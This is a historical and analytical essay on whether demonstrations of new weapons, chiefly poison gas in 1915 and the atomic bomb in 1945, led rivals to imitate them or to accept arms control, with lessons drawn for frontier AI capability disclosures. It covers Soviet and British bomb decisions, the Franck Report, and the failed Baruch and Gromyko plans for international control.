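# When Demonstrations of a New Weapon Lead to Arms Control and When They Lead to Imitation

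## Demonstrations, imitation and restraint

When a state uses, tests or announces a new weapon, other states learn that such a weapon is possible. Some build their own, some press for limits, and many do both, either at once or a few years apart. Their response depends on the weapon, what they learned from seeing it, and how far behind they think they are. The same question of how to respond now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where companies publish what their newest models can do and rival companies and governments read the results.

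Rivals copied both poison gas and the atomic bomb within five years, but the arms control that followed was different. On 22 April 1915 German troops released 160 tons of chlorine at Ypres in Flanders (Danish Institute for International Studies, *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, 2015). The British army made its own first gas attack five months later, on 25 September (The Independent). Ten years after that, a conference in Geneva drew up a protocol against using gas in war, dated 17 June 1925 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *1925 Geneva Protocol*). The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one just over four years later, on 29 August 1949 (Scientific American, 2009). No treaty has ever banned possession of the atomic bomb for every state. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans it only for the states that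 join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### What others learn from a demonstration

A *demonstration* is any event that shows others that a new capability exists. It can be use in war, a test, a public announcement or an unintended exposure, such as through a leak or spying. An event can take more than one of these forms. The Soviet test of August 1949 was also an unintended exposure, because the Soviet government did not announce it and an American plane detected the explosion on 3 September. In AI the usual form is the *capability disclosure*, a developer's public or private report of what a model can do, with or without access to the model. The most important disclosures concern *frontier AI*, the most capable models at a given time.

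States have some choice about how much to show. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, describe a peacetime trade-off between the political gain from revealing a secret capability and the wartime gain from hiding it. They find that states reveal more readily when others could duplicate the capability anyway and when the adversary may have no good countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest, for instance by letting rivals know that its missiles can hit ships at a certain range while keeping the technical data secret.

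Observers can learn several things from a demonstration, but seldom all at once. They may learn that the weapon is feasible, which spares a rival the risk of spending years on something impossible. They may also learn how useful it is. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that nobody knew the military advantages and drawbacks of gas before the First World War, when Germany tried it in search of a weapon that could decide the war. Observers may also learn whom the weapon harms, though sometimes only much later. The first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945, showed many of the explosion's effects, but the project's own scientists understood little about radioactive fallout for years afterward, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear Testing 1945–2009*.

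Finally, they can learn who is ahead, though appearances can mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's argument that American warships in the Cold War looked worse than Soviet ones but were better. Soviet designers crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks in plain view, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull.

Proof that a weapon works and wins battles is a reason to acquire it, while evidence of the harm it does is a reason to limit it, at least for those it might hit. News about who is ahead can encourage either response, because a *laggard* (a state or company behind in a technology) may hurry to catch up with the *leader* or may prefer a deal that keeps the leader from advancing further.

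*Imitation* means starting or speeding up a program to acquire the demonstrated capability or its equivalent. Some imitations are close copies. At Loos, the British released chlorine and let it drift on the wind, the method of the German chemist Fritz Haber, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas warfare* describes. The first Soviet bomb closely resembled the American plutonium bomb, a resemblance that Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets. Defences such as the gas masks that every army developed after 1915 do not count as imitation, because a state can want them whether or not it wants the weapon. The absence of imitation does not prove restraint, because a state may lack the capacity to copy the weapon. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* explains the spread of military innovations by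 states' capacity to adopt them.

### Kinds of restraint

*Restraint* is a limit on a weapon that changes what states do, whether or not the limit is in a treaty. *Arms control* is the more familiar term, and writers have used it both narrowly and broadly. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) collects definitions from the field's founding years. Robert Bowie defined it as any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whose definition became the most widely used, started from the interests that enemies share in avoiding a war neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war occurs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) judge success by behaviour, so an agreement fails if states develop, build and use the same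 weapons as before, even if many states signed it.

A *ban on use* forbids using a weapon in war but leaves states free to make and keep it. The standard example is the Geneva Protocol, which does not restrict development, production or stockpiling, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) notes. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would stop binding them once another state broke it, which is why NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes it as in effect a ban on first use. A *ban on possession*, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 or the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, also forbids making and keeping the weapon.

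Other agreements allow states to have a weapon but limit how many they hold or how they test it. New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026 (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). *Supplier controls* are agreed limits on exporting the materials, equipment or knowledge that a weapon requires. The Australia Group has restricted exports useful for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. It has no legal force, but Scharre and Lamberth report that states have complied with it. They conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success.

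Some restraint involves no written agreement. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, distinguishes between acting alone, bargaining tacitly, and negotiating as ways a state can try to calm a rival. Germany acted alone when it withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War, after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one. Scharre and Lamberth cite the American and Soviet decisions not to pursue anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs as examples of *tacit restraint*, where each side holds back because the other does. The anti-satellite example is shaky because both countries tested such weapons, and a year later Scharre and Lamberth wrote more cautiously of restraint in *deploying* them. A *confidence-building measure*, such as a hotline between capitals, does not count as restraint because it reduces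 misunderstanding without limiting any weapon.

A United Nations panel of government experts (2007) defined *verification* as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with an agreement. The methods range from factory inspections to satellite surveillance. The signatories of the 1922 naval treaty wrote down no verification procedure, perhaps because nobody can hide a battleship under construction. The panel warned that violations may go undetected or be impossible to prove when the items are *dual use*, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, as chlorine and most AI do. Monitoring that proves compliance may also expose military secrets, and this *transparency-security trade-off* helps explain why agreements are rare.

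### The security dilemma

Two states may both acquire a weapon even though each would prefer a world without it. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) described how this happens and called it the security dilemma. Groups with no authority above them gather power to be safe. This makes their neighbours less safe, so the neighbours gather power too, and the process continues because no group ever has enough.

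Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates the dilemma with the British and German navies before 1914. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid Germany's trade and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended. Germany built a powerful navy, which Britain saw as directed against it. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British often overlooked how exposed German trade already was to the British fleet.

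The decision to arm can be modeled as a game in which each of two states either holds back (C, for cooperate) or arms (D, for defect). Each pair of letters gives a state's own choice first. In the Stag Hunt, a state ranks the outcomes CC > DC > DD > CD, so it likes mutual restraint best and arms only if it doubts that the other will hold back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ranking is DC > CC > DD > CD, so a state that plays once will arm whatever the other does, though cooperation becomes possible if the game repeats indefinitely. CD ranks last in both games because it leaves the state as the only one without the weapon.

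Suppose the leader has just demonstrated a new weapon, so the laggard is already in CD. The laggard can copy the weapon without anyone's consent and move to DD, which it prefers to CD under either ranking, but it can reach CC only if the leader gives something up. This partly explains why imitation is so common. It also suggests where restraint might come from. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual restraint brings greater benefits, when being exploited does less harm, when an arms race does more harm, or when each side has better grounds to expect the other to hold back. A demonstration that frightens everyone makes DD seem more harmful.

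Decision makers do not always consider every possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The author compared three outcomes (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build) and favoured building, but did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

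### The cases

The table dates the main cases. "First match" means the first comparable use, test or launch by another state, so the program behind it began before the date given.

| Weapon | Demonstration | First match | First agreement afterwards | What the agreement limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | 22 April 1915 | 25 September 1915 | 17 June 1925 | Use in war |
| Biological weapons | Programs mostly secret | Programs mostly secret | 17 June 1925; 10 April 1972 | Use in war; then possession |
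| Atomic bomb | 6 August 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 5 August 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 5 August 1963 | The same tests |
| Long-range missile (Sputnik) | 4 October 1957 | 31 January 1958 | 26 May 1972 | Number of launchers |
| Multiple warheads on one missile | 16 August 1968 | 1973 | 18 June 1979 | Number of missiles carrying them |
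| Atomic bomb in a new state (India) | 18 May 1974 | 28 May 1998 | 1978 | Nuclear exports |
| Missile that destroys a satellite | 13 September 1985 | 11 January 2007 | December 2022 | Destructive tests, by voluntary pledge |
| Blinding lasers | None in war | None in war | 13 October 1995 | Use and transfer |

Several entries in the table depend on a choice about what to count. In 1899, states agreed not to fire gas in projectiles, so an agreement on gas also preceded its demonstration. A 1959 treaty barred nuclear explosions in Antarctica, where no one was planning any. The 1979 agreement on multiple warheads never entered into force. The satellite row omits earlier Soviet weapons that approached their targets in orbit.

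### Why the record is hard to read

Seven of the nine rows have dates for both a match and an agreement, so imitation and restraint are usually not alternatives. The match came first in six of those seven. The exception is India's test, where the agreement bound exporters and did not need the consent of the states that wanted a bomb. Rivals may negotiate only after they have caught up, but these cases cannot establish that, because there are few of them and they were chosen for being instructive, which makes them a poor sample.

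A treaty may also follow a test without being caused by it. Scharre and Lamberth trace the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons partly to ancient prohibitions on poison. On that view, the gas attacks of 1915 to 1918 revived an old rule. States also sign treaties for mixed reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and gives the naval agreements between the world wars as an example of advantage, since the United States and Britain held Japan to six ships for every ten of theirs. A signature on such a treaty is weak evidence that a state had become more cooperative. Internal documents could settle some of these questions, but few are available for the Soviet Union, which was a party to most of the agreements in the table.

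Nobody can count the weapons that states have successfully hidden, because there was no demonstration and no visible reaction. Weapons that nobody built are nearly as hard to count. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), argues that historians remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget the weapons that states never built, so the record understates restraint. His list includes radiological "death dust", a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed, and most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. He may be right about the direction of the bias, but its size depends on the states' motives, which he concedes are difficult to recover. Some of these projects ended because officials thought them too risky, others because they seemed too expensive or unlikely to work.

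Even with perfect records, the cases would be few, and they are not independent. The United States and the Soviet Union appear in most of them, and each agreement between the two made the next one easier. Analysts who want more cases have to look beyond weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares how eight sets of treaties end, and it includes the agreements on climate and the ozone layer to reach that number. Whether a treaty counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restrained both superpowers for decades before it collapsed, so a scholar writing in 1990 would have had good reason to call it a success.

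With so few cases, conclusions depend heavily on interpretation, and readers can draw opposite lessons from the same case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons AI researchers have drawn from the early atomic years. Most treat the failed American plan of 1946 for international control as a warning, while others see the same period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. More can be learned by checking, in each case, whether officials cited the demonstration when they made their decision and whether the limit they accepted stopped anything they had planned to build.

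## How Hiroshima sped up other bomb programs

Before August 1945, any government that wanted an atomic bomb had to spend heavily on something that might not work, and some leading physicists doubted that it would. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime atomic research, was in British custody when the BBC's six o'clock news reported the bombing of Hiroshima. He first supposed that some dilettante had fooled the Americans, but by the nine o'clock bulletin he and his colleagues accepted the report, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018. When Germany's armaments minister asked in 1942 what a bomb would require, Heisenberg had named such a small sum that the minister decided the physicists were not serious.

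### What proof is worth to an imitator

Suppose a bomb program costs 10 and a working bomb is worth 25 to the state that builds it. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected net value is 25*p* − 10, which is positive only when *p* is above 40%. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Illustration | Chance of success | Cost | Worth of success | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a demonstration | 30% | 10 | 25 | −2.5 |
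| After a demonstration | 90% | 10 | 25 | +12.5 |
| After it, knowing which approaches worked | 90% | 8 | 25 | +14.5 |
| After it, for a state with a strong ally | 90% | 10 | 8 | −2.8 |

The only difference between the first row and the second is that the state has become more confident of success. Its wealth and the quality of its scientists are the same. A state that already put its chances at 85% would gain much less, because going from 85% to 90% adds only 1.25.

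A large program also needs a ruler's backing, and few rulers can check the physics themselves. Before a demonstration, they have to trust their scientists and spies, who may be wrong or deceiving them. Afterwards, they can learn from newspapers that the weapon works.

The third row covers the help an imitator gets from knowing which approaches are worth funding. This knowledge may save time rather than money. Holloway notes that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path to a bomb at once, because Stalin wanted one as quickly as possible. The example also assumes a bomb is always worth 25, although it may be worth more once a rival has one.

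### The Soviet program before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists were publishing on nuclear chain reactions by 1939. Michael Gordin, another historian of the Soviet bomb, said in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council that the Soviet Union started making a bomb three times, in 1940, in 1943 and "in earnest" in 1945. The German invasion of June 1941 ended the first attempt.

A month after the invasion, a committee of British scientists reported that a bomb was possible and might take two or three years. The report led Churchill to decide to build one. In October, Roosevelt's science adviser briefed him on it, and Roosevelt told the adviser to explore the idea. The same month a Soviet agent in London got the report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. According to Holloway, this was because the German army was driving towards Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign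 intelligence, suspected a trap. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's book, quotes an intelligence officer who recalled that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. Unlike a secret report, the destruction of a city is evidence of feasibility that an enemy cannot forge.

American secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that an article of his had drawn no response in American journals, and concluded that the Americans had stopped publishing because they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin to say so. Ethan Pollock retells the episode in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (2011), a symposium on Gordin's work by Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues.

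Stalin approved a small project on 28 September 1942. The Soviet State Defense Committee's order *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) required the Academy of Sciences to resume its research and report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, doubted that the work could help in the war. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and Beria asked Stalin for only about 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed at most about 1,000 people.

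### Two weeks in August

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put a nine-member committee chaired by Beria in charge of all atomic work, including the production of a bomb. The new committee decided how much money, labour and material the program needed, and state planners had to provide them. Outside organizations needed special permission to ask about the program's work. The State Defense Committee also ordered Beria to organize more spying on foreign atomic bombs, so the demonstration increased espionage as well as research.

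In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951. The Soviet Union had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

The evidence connecting the order of 20 August to Hiroshima is its timing and later testimony, since the order does not mention the bombing. The timing is persuasive. The war in Europe had ended three months earlier, but the request of May shows that peace there had not by itself made the bomb a priority. In July, at the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Three Soviet officials who were there recalled Stalin saying afterwards that the Soviet project would have to speed up, but it was reorganized only after the Americans had used the bomb.

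An essay from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says that Hiroshima shocked Stalin less than one might suppose because he had long known about the American project. Holloway agrees that Stalin knew about the project but still calls the bombing a shock. He has seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and the bomb was more destructive than Soviet leaders had expected. The two accounts are compatible if Stalin knew that the Americans were building a bomb but had not grasped what it would do.

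The bombing also settled a moral question for the scientists. Gordin found almost no moral doubt in their later reflections, because they felt that the Americans had already decided to bring such a weapon into the world. Beria used American explosions to judge the Soviet one. Shortly after the first Soviet test, he asked one of the two Soviet observers who had attended the American tests of 1946 whether it had looked the same.

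### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of its wartime bomb program, the Manhattan Project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the book, which is usually called the Smyth Report. He described it as a general account rather than a technical treatise, and said that secrecy had forced him to leave out many developments.

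Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the government published this information because the scientists wanted citizens to have the facts and the army wanted to set limits on what anyone could say. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, guarded the technical details but not general facts, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked, because he thought people could learn those too easily from the newspapers. Critics at the time answered that the general facts were the valuable part, since anyone who pursued the right methods would discover the details. Schweber and colleagues quote Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the project, as saying that the publication showed other countries which route to follow.

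The Soviet government had the report translated quickly and with great care. The translators worked mainly from the second American edition, but they restored a sentence about a reactor problem that the Americans had cut from it. An American physicist who compared the texts in 1948 concluded that the Soviets had missed very little. Gordin adds that the published book was more useful than the stolen papers to most people on the Soviet project, because the translation circulated widely while only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the papers. Barton Bernstein, writing in the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, however, thinks it is still unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because so much about the program remains secret.

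### Demonstration, spying and Soviet science

The bomb the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 was a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, though probably not an exact one. The Soviet Union had made this choice by June 1946, when the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out plans for a counterpart of the American plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

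Spying made the Soviet copy possible. In his book, as reported by Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway estimates that without spying the Soviets would probably have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than they did. Gordin thinks people overrate espionage, since so much information was already in print and the stolen papers were incomplete and often out of date. Beria trusted the papers so little that he set up parallel laboratories to check them. German specialists also helped. Pavel Oleynikov, a group leader at a Russian nuclear centre quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), judged that the Soviets did not need the Germans but moved faster with their help.

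None of this would have helped a country without good physicists. Kurchatov understood the British report as soon as he saw it in late 1942, and told his superiors that a bomb was more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Groves, an engineer, gave little weight to such physicists. He believed that industry would hold the Soviets back and predicted that they would need about 20 years to build a bomb.

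He also had a reason he could not make public. He had cornered what he believed was 97% of the world's known uranium. Uranium supply was a real obstacle for the Soviet project. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. Its prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946, and in 1951 about half of the 600,000 people on the project were looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov's first schedule had promised a bomb in 1947, so the Soviet test came about two years late, though still years earlier than the Americans had expected.

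Holloway has estimated how many years espionage saved the Soviet program, but nobody has done the same for the bombing of Hiroshima. After August 1945 the program grew and gained a stronger claim on scarce resources, and Hiroshima is the best explanation for both changes. Without the bombing, Soviet scientists would probably have continued laboratory work until something else persuaded Stalin to expand the program. Holloway believes Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case, and Pollock and Gordin lean the same way. If they are right, Hiroshima affected when the Soviet Union got the bomb more than whether it did.

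It is harder to say which part of the news moved Stalin. He learned that the bomb worked and that the United States was willing to use it, and he expected the Americans to exploit their monopoly in the peace settlement. In the table's terms, the chance of success and the worth of success both rose in the same week, so we cannot separate their effects in the Soviet case.

### Britain's decision

The British case comes closer to separating them, because the government had much less to learn about whether a bomb was feasible. British scientists had shown in 1941 that a bomb was possible, and many of them then worked on the American one. After the war, the government still had to decide whether Britain needed its own bomb and could pay for it.

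Britain's new prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote his first memorandum on the bomb in August 1945 and set up a small committee of ministers to deal with it. By September, according to the historian Andrew Brown, Britain had contingency plans for producing plutonium. Attlee hoped to continue the wartime partnership with the United States, but in August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information even with allies. Attlee also rejected American officials' arguments that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure and would not fit with the international control of atomic energy then under discussion at the United Nations.

 

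On 8 January 1947, a small committee of British ministers that never met again agreed to develop an atomic weapon in secret. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, describes the country's finances as desperate and says the spending ministers were not at the meeting. The NATO alliance was more than two years away, so Britain could not count on American bombs to deter an attack. Pride mattered too. A scientific adviser recalled decades later that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

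The end of American cooperation removed Britain's cheaper alternative to building its own bomb, but it cannot fully explain the British program, because planning began almost a year before the McMahon Act. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, more than five years after deciding to build it. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order, though it had less direct experience of the American project. Once a state knew that a bomb was possible, its progress depended heavily on how much it was willing to spend.

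### The states that never built one

Proof that an atomic bomb was feasible has not been enough to make most states build one. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who cites both statements in the magazine Asterisk, counts nine nuclear-armed states today and about two dozen others that keep some capacity to build a bomb as a hedge.

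Kennedy was relying on a secret study that named eight likely candidates. China, India, Israel and South Africa built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, were about as capable but did not build any. Pakistan and North Korea succeeded despite being much poorer, so cost alone cannot explain which states built bombs. A Pakistani leader said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to, and a state that wants a bomb that badly will spend a great deal on it.

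Most states had less reason to want a bomb. Rosenthal and Stern (2019), included in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, write that Hiroshima revealed the greatest secret, that a nuclear weapon was possible. They also argue that a state has no incentive to acquire nuclear weapons if its security needs are met without them, and they give NATO and the American alliance with Japan as examples. In the last row of the table, an ally's protection reduces the value of a bomb from 25 to 8, so building one is not worthwhile even at a 90% chance of success.

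A promise of protection restrains a state only as far as the state believes it. Britain tested its bomb three years after NATO's founding, and *The Nuclear Certificate*, an introduction to the British cabinet papers, lists insurance against an American withdrawal among the reasons for keeping it. Robichaud describes allies having to give up nuclear ambitions in exchange for protection, so their restraint reflected pressure as well as reassurance. Export controls, the threat of sanctions and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later further discouraged states from building bombs.

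Robichaud thinks a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these. He ties it to the taboo on using them, which began to form as the public learned the details of what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His view is difficult to test because many of the states that accepted the norm also had allies or faced no enemy that a bomb would deter. If he is right, the bombing that led Stalin to order a crash program within two weeks also helped, over decades, to persuade other governments not to start programs of their own.

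## Why the bomb did not lead to international control in 1946

On 11 June 1945, eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven Manhattan Project scientists warned the American government that the way it first revealed the bomb might decide whether nations could ever agree to control it. James Franck, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired the group, which included Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had held such a weapon without using it, and offer to renounce it if other nations would help to supervise a ban.

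### The case for a harmless demonstration

The scientists believed that every great power would dread nuclear war, so only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. They thought an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy trust, because other countries would be unlikely to believe that a nation which had developed the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning now wanted to abolish it.

The Franck Report also leaned towards not demonstrating the bomb if an international agreement was unlikely. The race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", wherever the bomb went off. Without a demonstration, rivals would join only reluctantly, because they would not be sure the bomb worked. The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to make up the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. Waiting had risks too, since the public might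 not pay for a weapon it had never seen, and leaks could start the race anyway.

A desert test would have revealed the same secret as Hiroshima, and by the scientists' own reasoning it was worth doing only if an agreement followed at once.

The government put the question to four physicists, among them J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They answered on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They sided with colleagues who thought that military use would save American lives and improve international prospects. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Compton, one of the four, had already objected to Franck's proposal, arguing that unless the bomb was used in this war, the world would have no adequate warning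 about the next one. On 21 June the committee advising on the bomb agreed with the physicists, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

Franck's group was mostly asking what would help negotiations after the war, while Compton's had to say what would end it. Compton's two-page reply does not explain why a demonstration would have failed to move Japan. Franck's group was close to right about how soon the Soviets would have a bomb, since they tested one four years later. The group's claim about trust is weaker, because it assumed that Stalin wanted an agreement and lacked only confidence in the Americans.

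The four physicists made one proposal that might have tested this with little effort. They wanted the government to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask how they could all cooperate. Little came of the proposal beyond Truman's vague remark to Stalin at Potsdam.

### The American plan

Hiroshima created pressure for restraint, and by the end of 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines these negotiations for lessons about technologies such as AI. Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that such radical plans for international control became official policy. They attribute this to the public's fear of losing whole cities in the next war, the sense that ordinary politics had failed, and the new prestige of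 the atomic scientists, who lobbied hard for control.

Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group led by Oppenheimer to design a system of international control. The group thought inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its owner's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the other countries would be alerted and would have plants of their own to fall back on.

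Nations could still have nuclear power, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, though people at the time believed it was.

The harder problem was how to move to international control. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes surveying the world's uranium and taking control of it the Authority's first job. The United States would hand over its bombs, factories and secrets in later stages. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the Americans would still have their plants at home and would be "in a favorable position". Oppenheimer's group left the order of most other steps to diplomats, reasoning that it would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan worked. That was logical, but the talks would later stall over the order of the steps.

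Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but returned much of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which he made in his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He said that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect violators. He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so there would be no time for long debate.

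Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that removing the veto would have been worth much. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and other states could make that threat without a vote. But the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against a Security Council on which the United States and its allies had the majority. Baruch's proposal to remove it gave Stalin a good reason to object and would have added very little enforcement.

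### Who would give up what first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order of the American plan. It would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons at once. According to OSTI's *International Control*, he wanted to consider how to enforce the ban only after it was in force.

| | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium | States ban atomic weapons |
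| American bombs | The US gives them up once controls and penalties work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Inspection | Begins with the uranium survey | Follows the ban |
| Penalties | The treaty sets them, with no veto | Each state's own laws set them, and the veto stays |
| If the plan fails halfway | The US has bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is | The US has no bombs, and nobody has inspected Soviet plants |

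The last row explains most of the quarrel. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to disclose both its progress and its uranium before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could stop after the early stages having given up little. They treat it as a feature of Baruch's plan, but the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had also put uranium first.

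The order of steps in Gromyko's plan was just as lopsided. The United States had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. It would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether Stalin was building his own. As in the arms-race game described earlier, each side's plan required the other to risk being the only one without the weapon.

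At first Gromyko played down inspection. *Atomic Energy Control*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reports a speech in which he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that no inspection could guarantee peace. The Soviet position later shifted. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, from the Wilson Center, describes a letter of 12 October in which a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

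Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* slightly overstates the deadlock when it says that neither side "budged an inch" in these six months. But the proposed new inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and in 1948 Soviet delegates still had instructions to insist on a ban before discussing production quotas.

In December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block, so it went no further. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their bomb programs throughout the talks.

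### The tests at Bikini

In July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch and Gromyko spoke, the American armed forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. They had moved the islanders away and assembled 242 ships to learn what the bomb would do to a fleet. The military also wanted publicity. Observers came from eleven nations and 168 journalists reported from a nearby ship, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Operation Crossroads* (2025). Oppenheimer had written to Truman in May opposing the tests because he thought calculations and models would give more useful information for far less money.

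The Bikini tests resembled the demonstration Franck's group had wanted, an explosion on a remote island before foreign witnesses, but they lacked the offer that was supposed to go with it. Franck's group had wanted the United States to be able to say that it had the bomb and had not used it. By the time of the tests, the United States had used it twice and was studying how to use it at sea.

There is little evidence of how the tests affected the Soviet government. Two Soviet observers attended on behalf of the UN commission. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that one of them, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb. It says he told an American scientist that the purpose of the tests was "to frighten the Soviets" but that the Soviets were "not afraid". An official in his position would probably have said so whether or not it was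 true.

The tests cannot have caused the deadlock, because the two governments had proposed incompatible plans before the first test. The tests may have hardened Soviet opinion, but Holloway's account of the messages between Stalin and Molotov that autumn does not mention them.

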